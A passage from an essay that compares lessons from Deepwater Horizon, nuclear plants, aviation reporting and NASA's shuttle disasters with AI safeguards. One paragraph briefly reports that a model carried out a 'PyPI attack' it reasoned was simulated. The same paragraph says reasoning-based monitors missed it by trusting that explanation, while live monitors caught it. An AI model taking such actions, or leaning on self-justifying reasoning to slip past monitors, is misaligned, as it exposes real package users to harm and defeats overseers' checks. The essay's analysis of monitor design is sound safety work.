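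Such procedures help only if people recognise warnings. In 2010 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico got abnormal readings from a pressure test and convinced themselves that the cause was harmless. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died.

Nuclear plants rely less on anyone noticing the warning, because their designers add enough backup systems that a plant can often survive several failures, including unexpected ones. AI developers can do something similar with safeguards that fail for different reasons. A check that relies on the model's own explanation can fail along with the model. When Anthropic replayed its own incidents, it found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI attack because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was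 simulated.

Aviation makes mistakes easier to report. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved, so no one can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

NASA's history gives the clearest evidence of which changes last. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and created a new safety office. The joint did not cause another accident in the shuttle's remaining 110 flights, but the change in how NASA made decisions was less durable. Insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle, and because the shuttle always returned safely, managers came to see this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the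 shuttle broke apart on its way home, killing all seven people on board. The investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and that engineers worried about the wing had once again needed to prove that it was unsafe.
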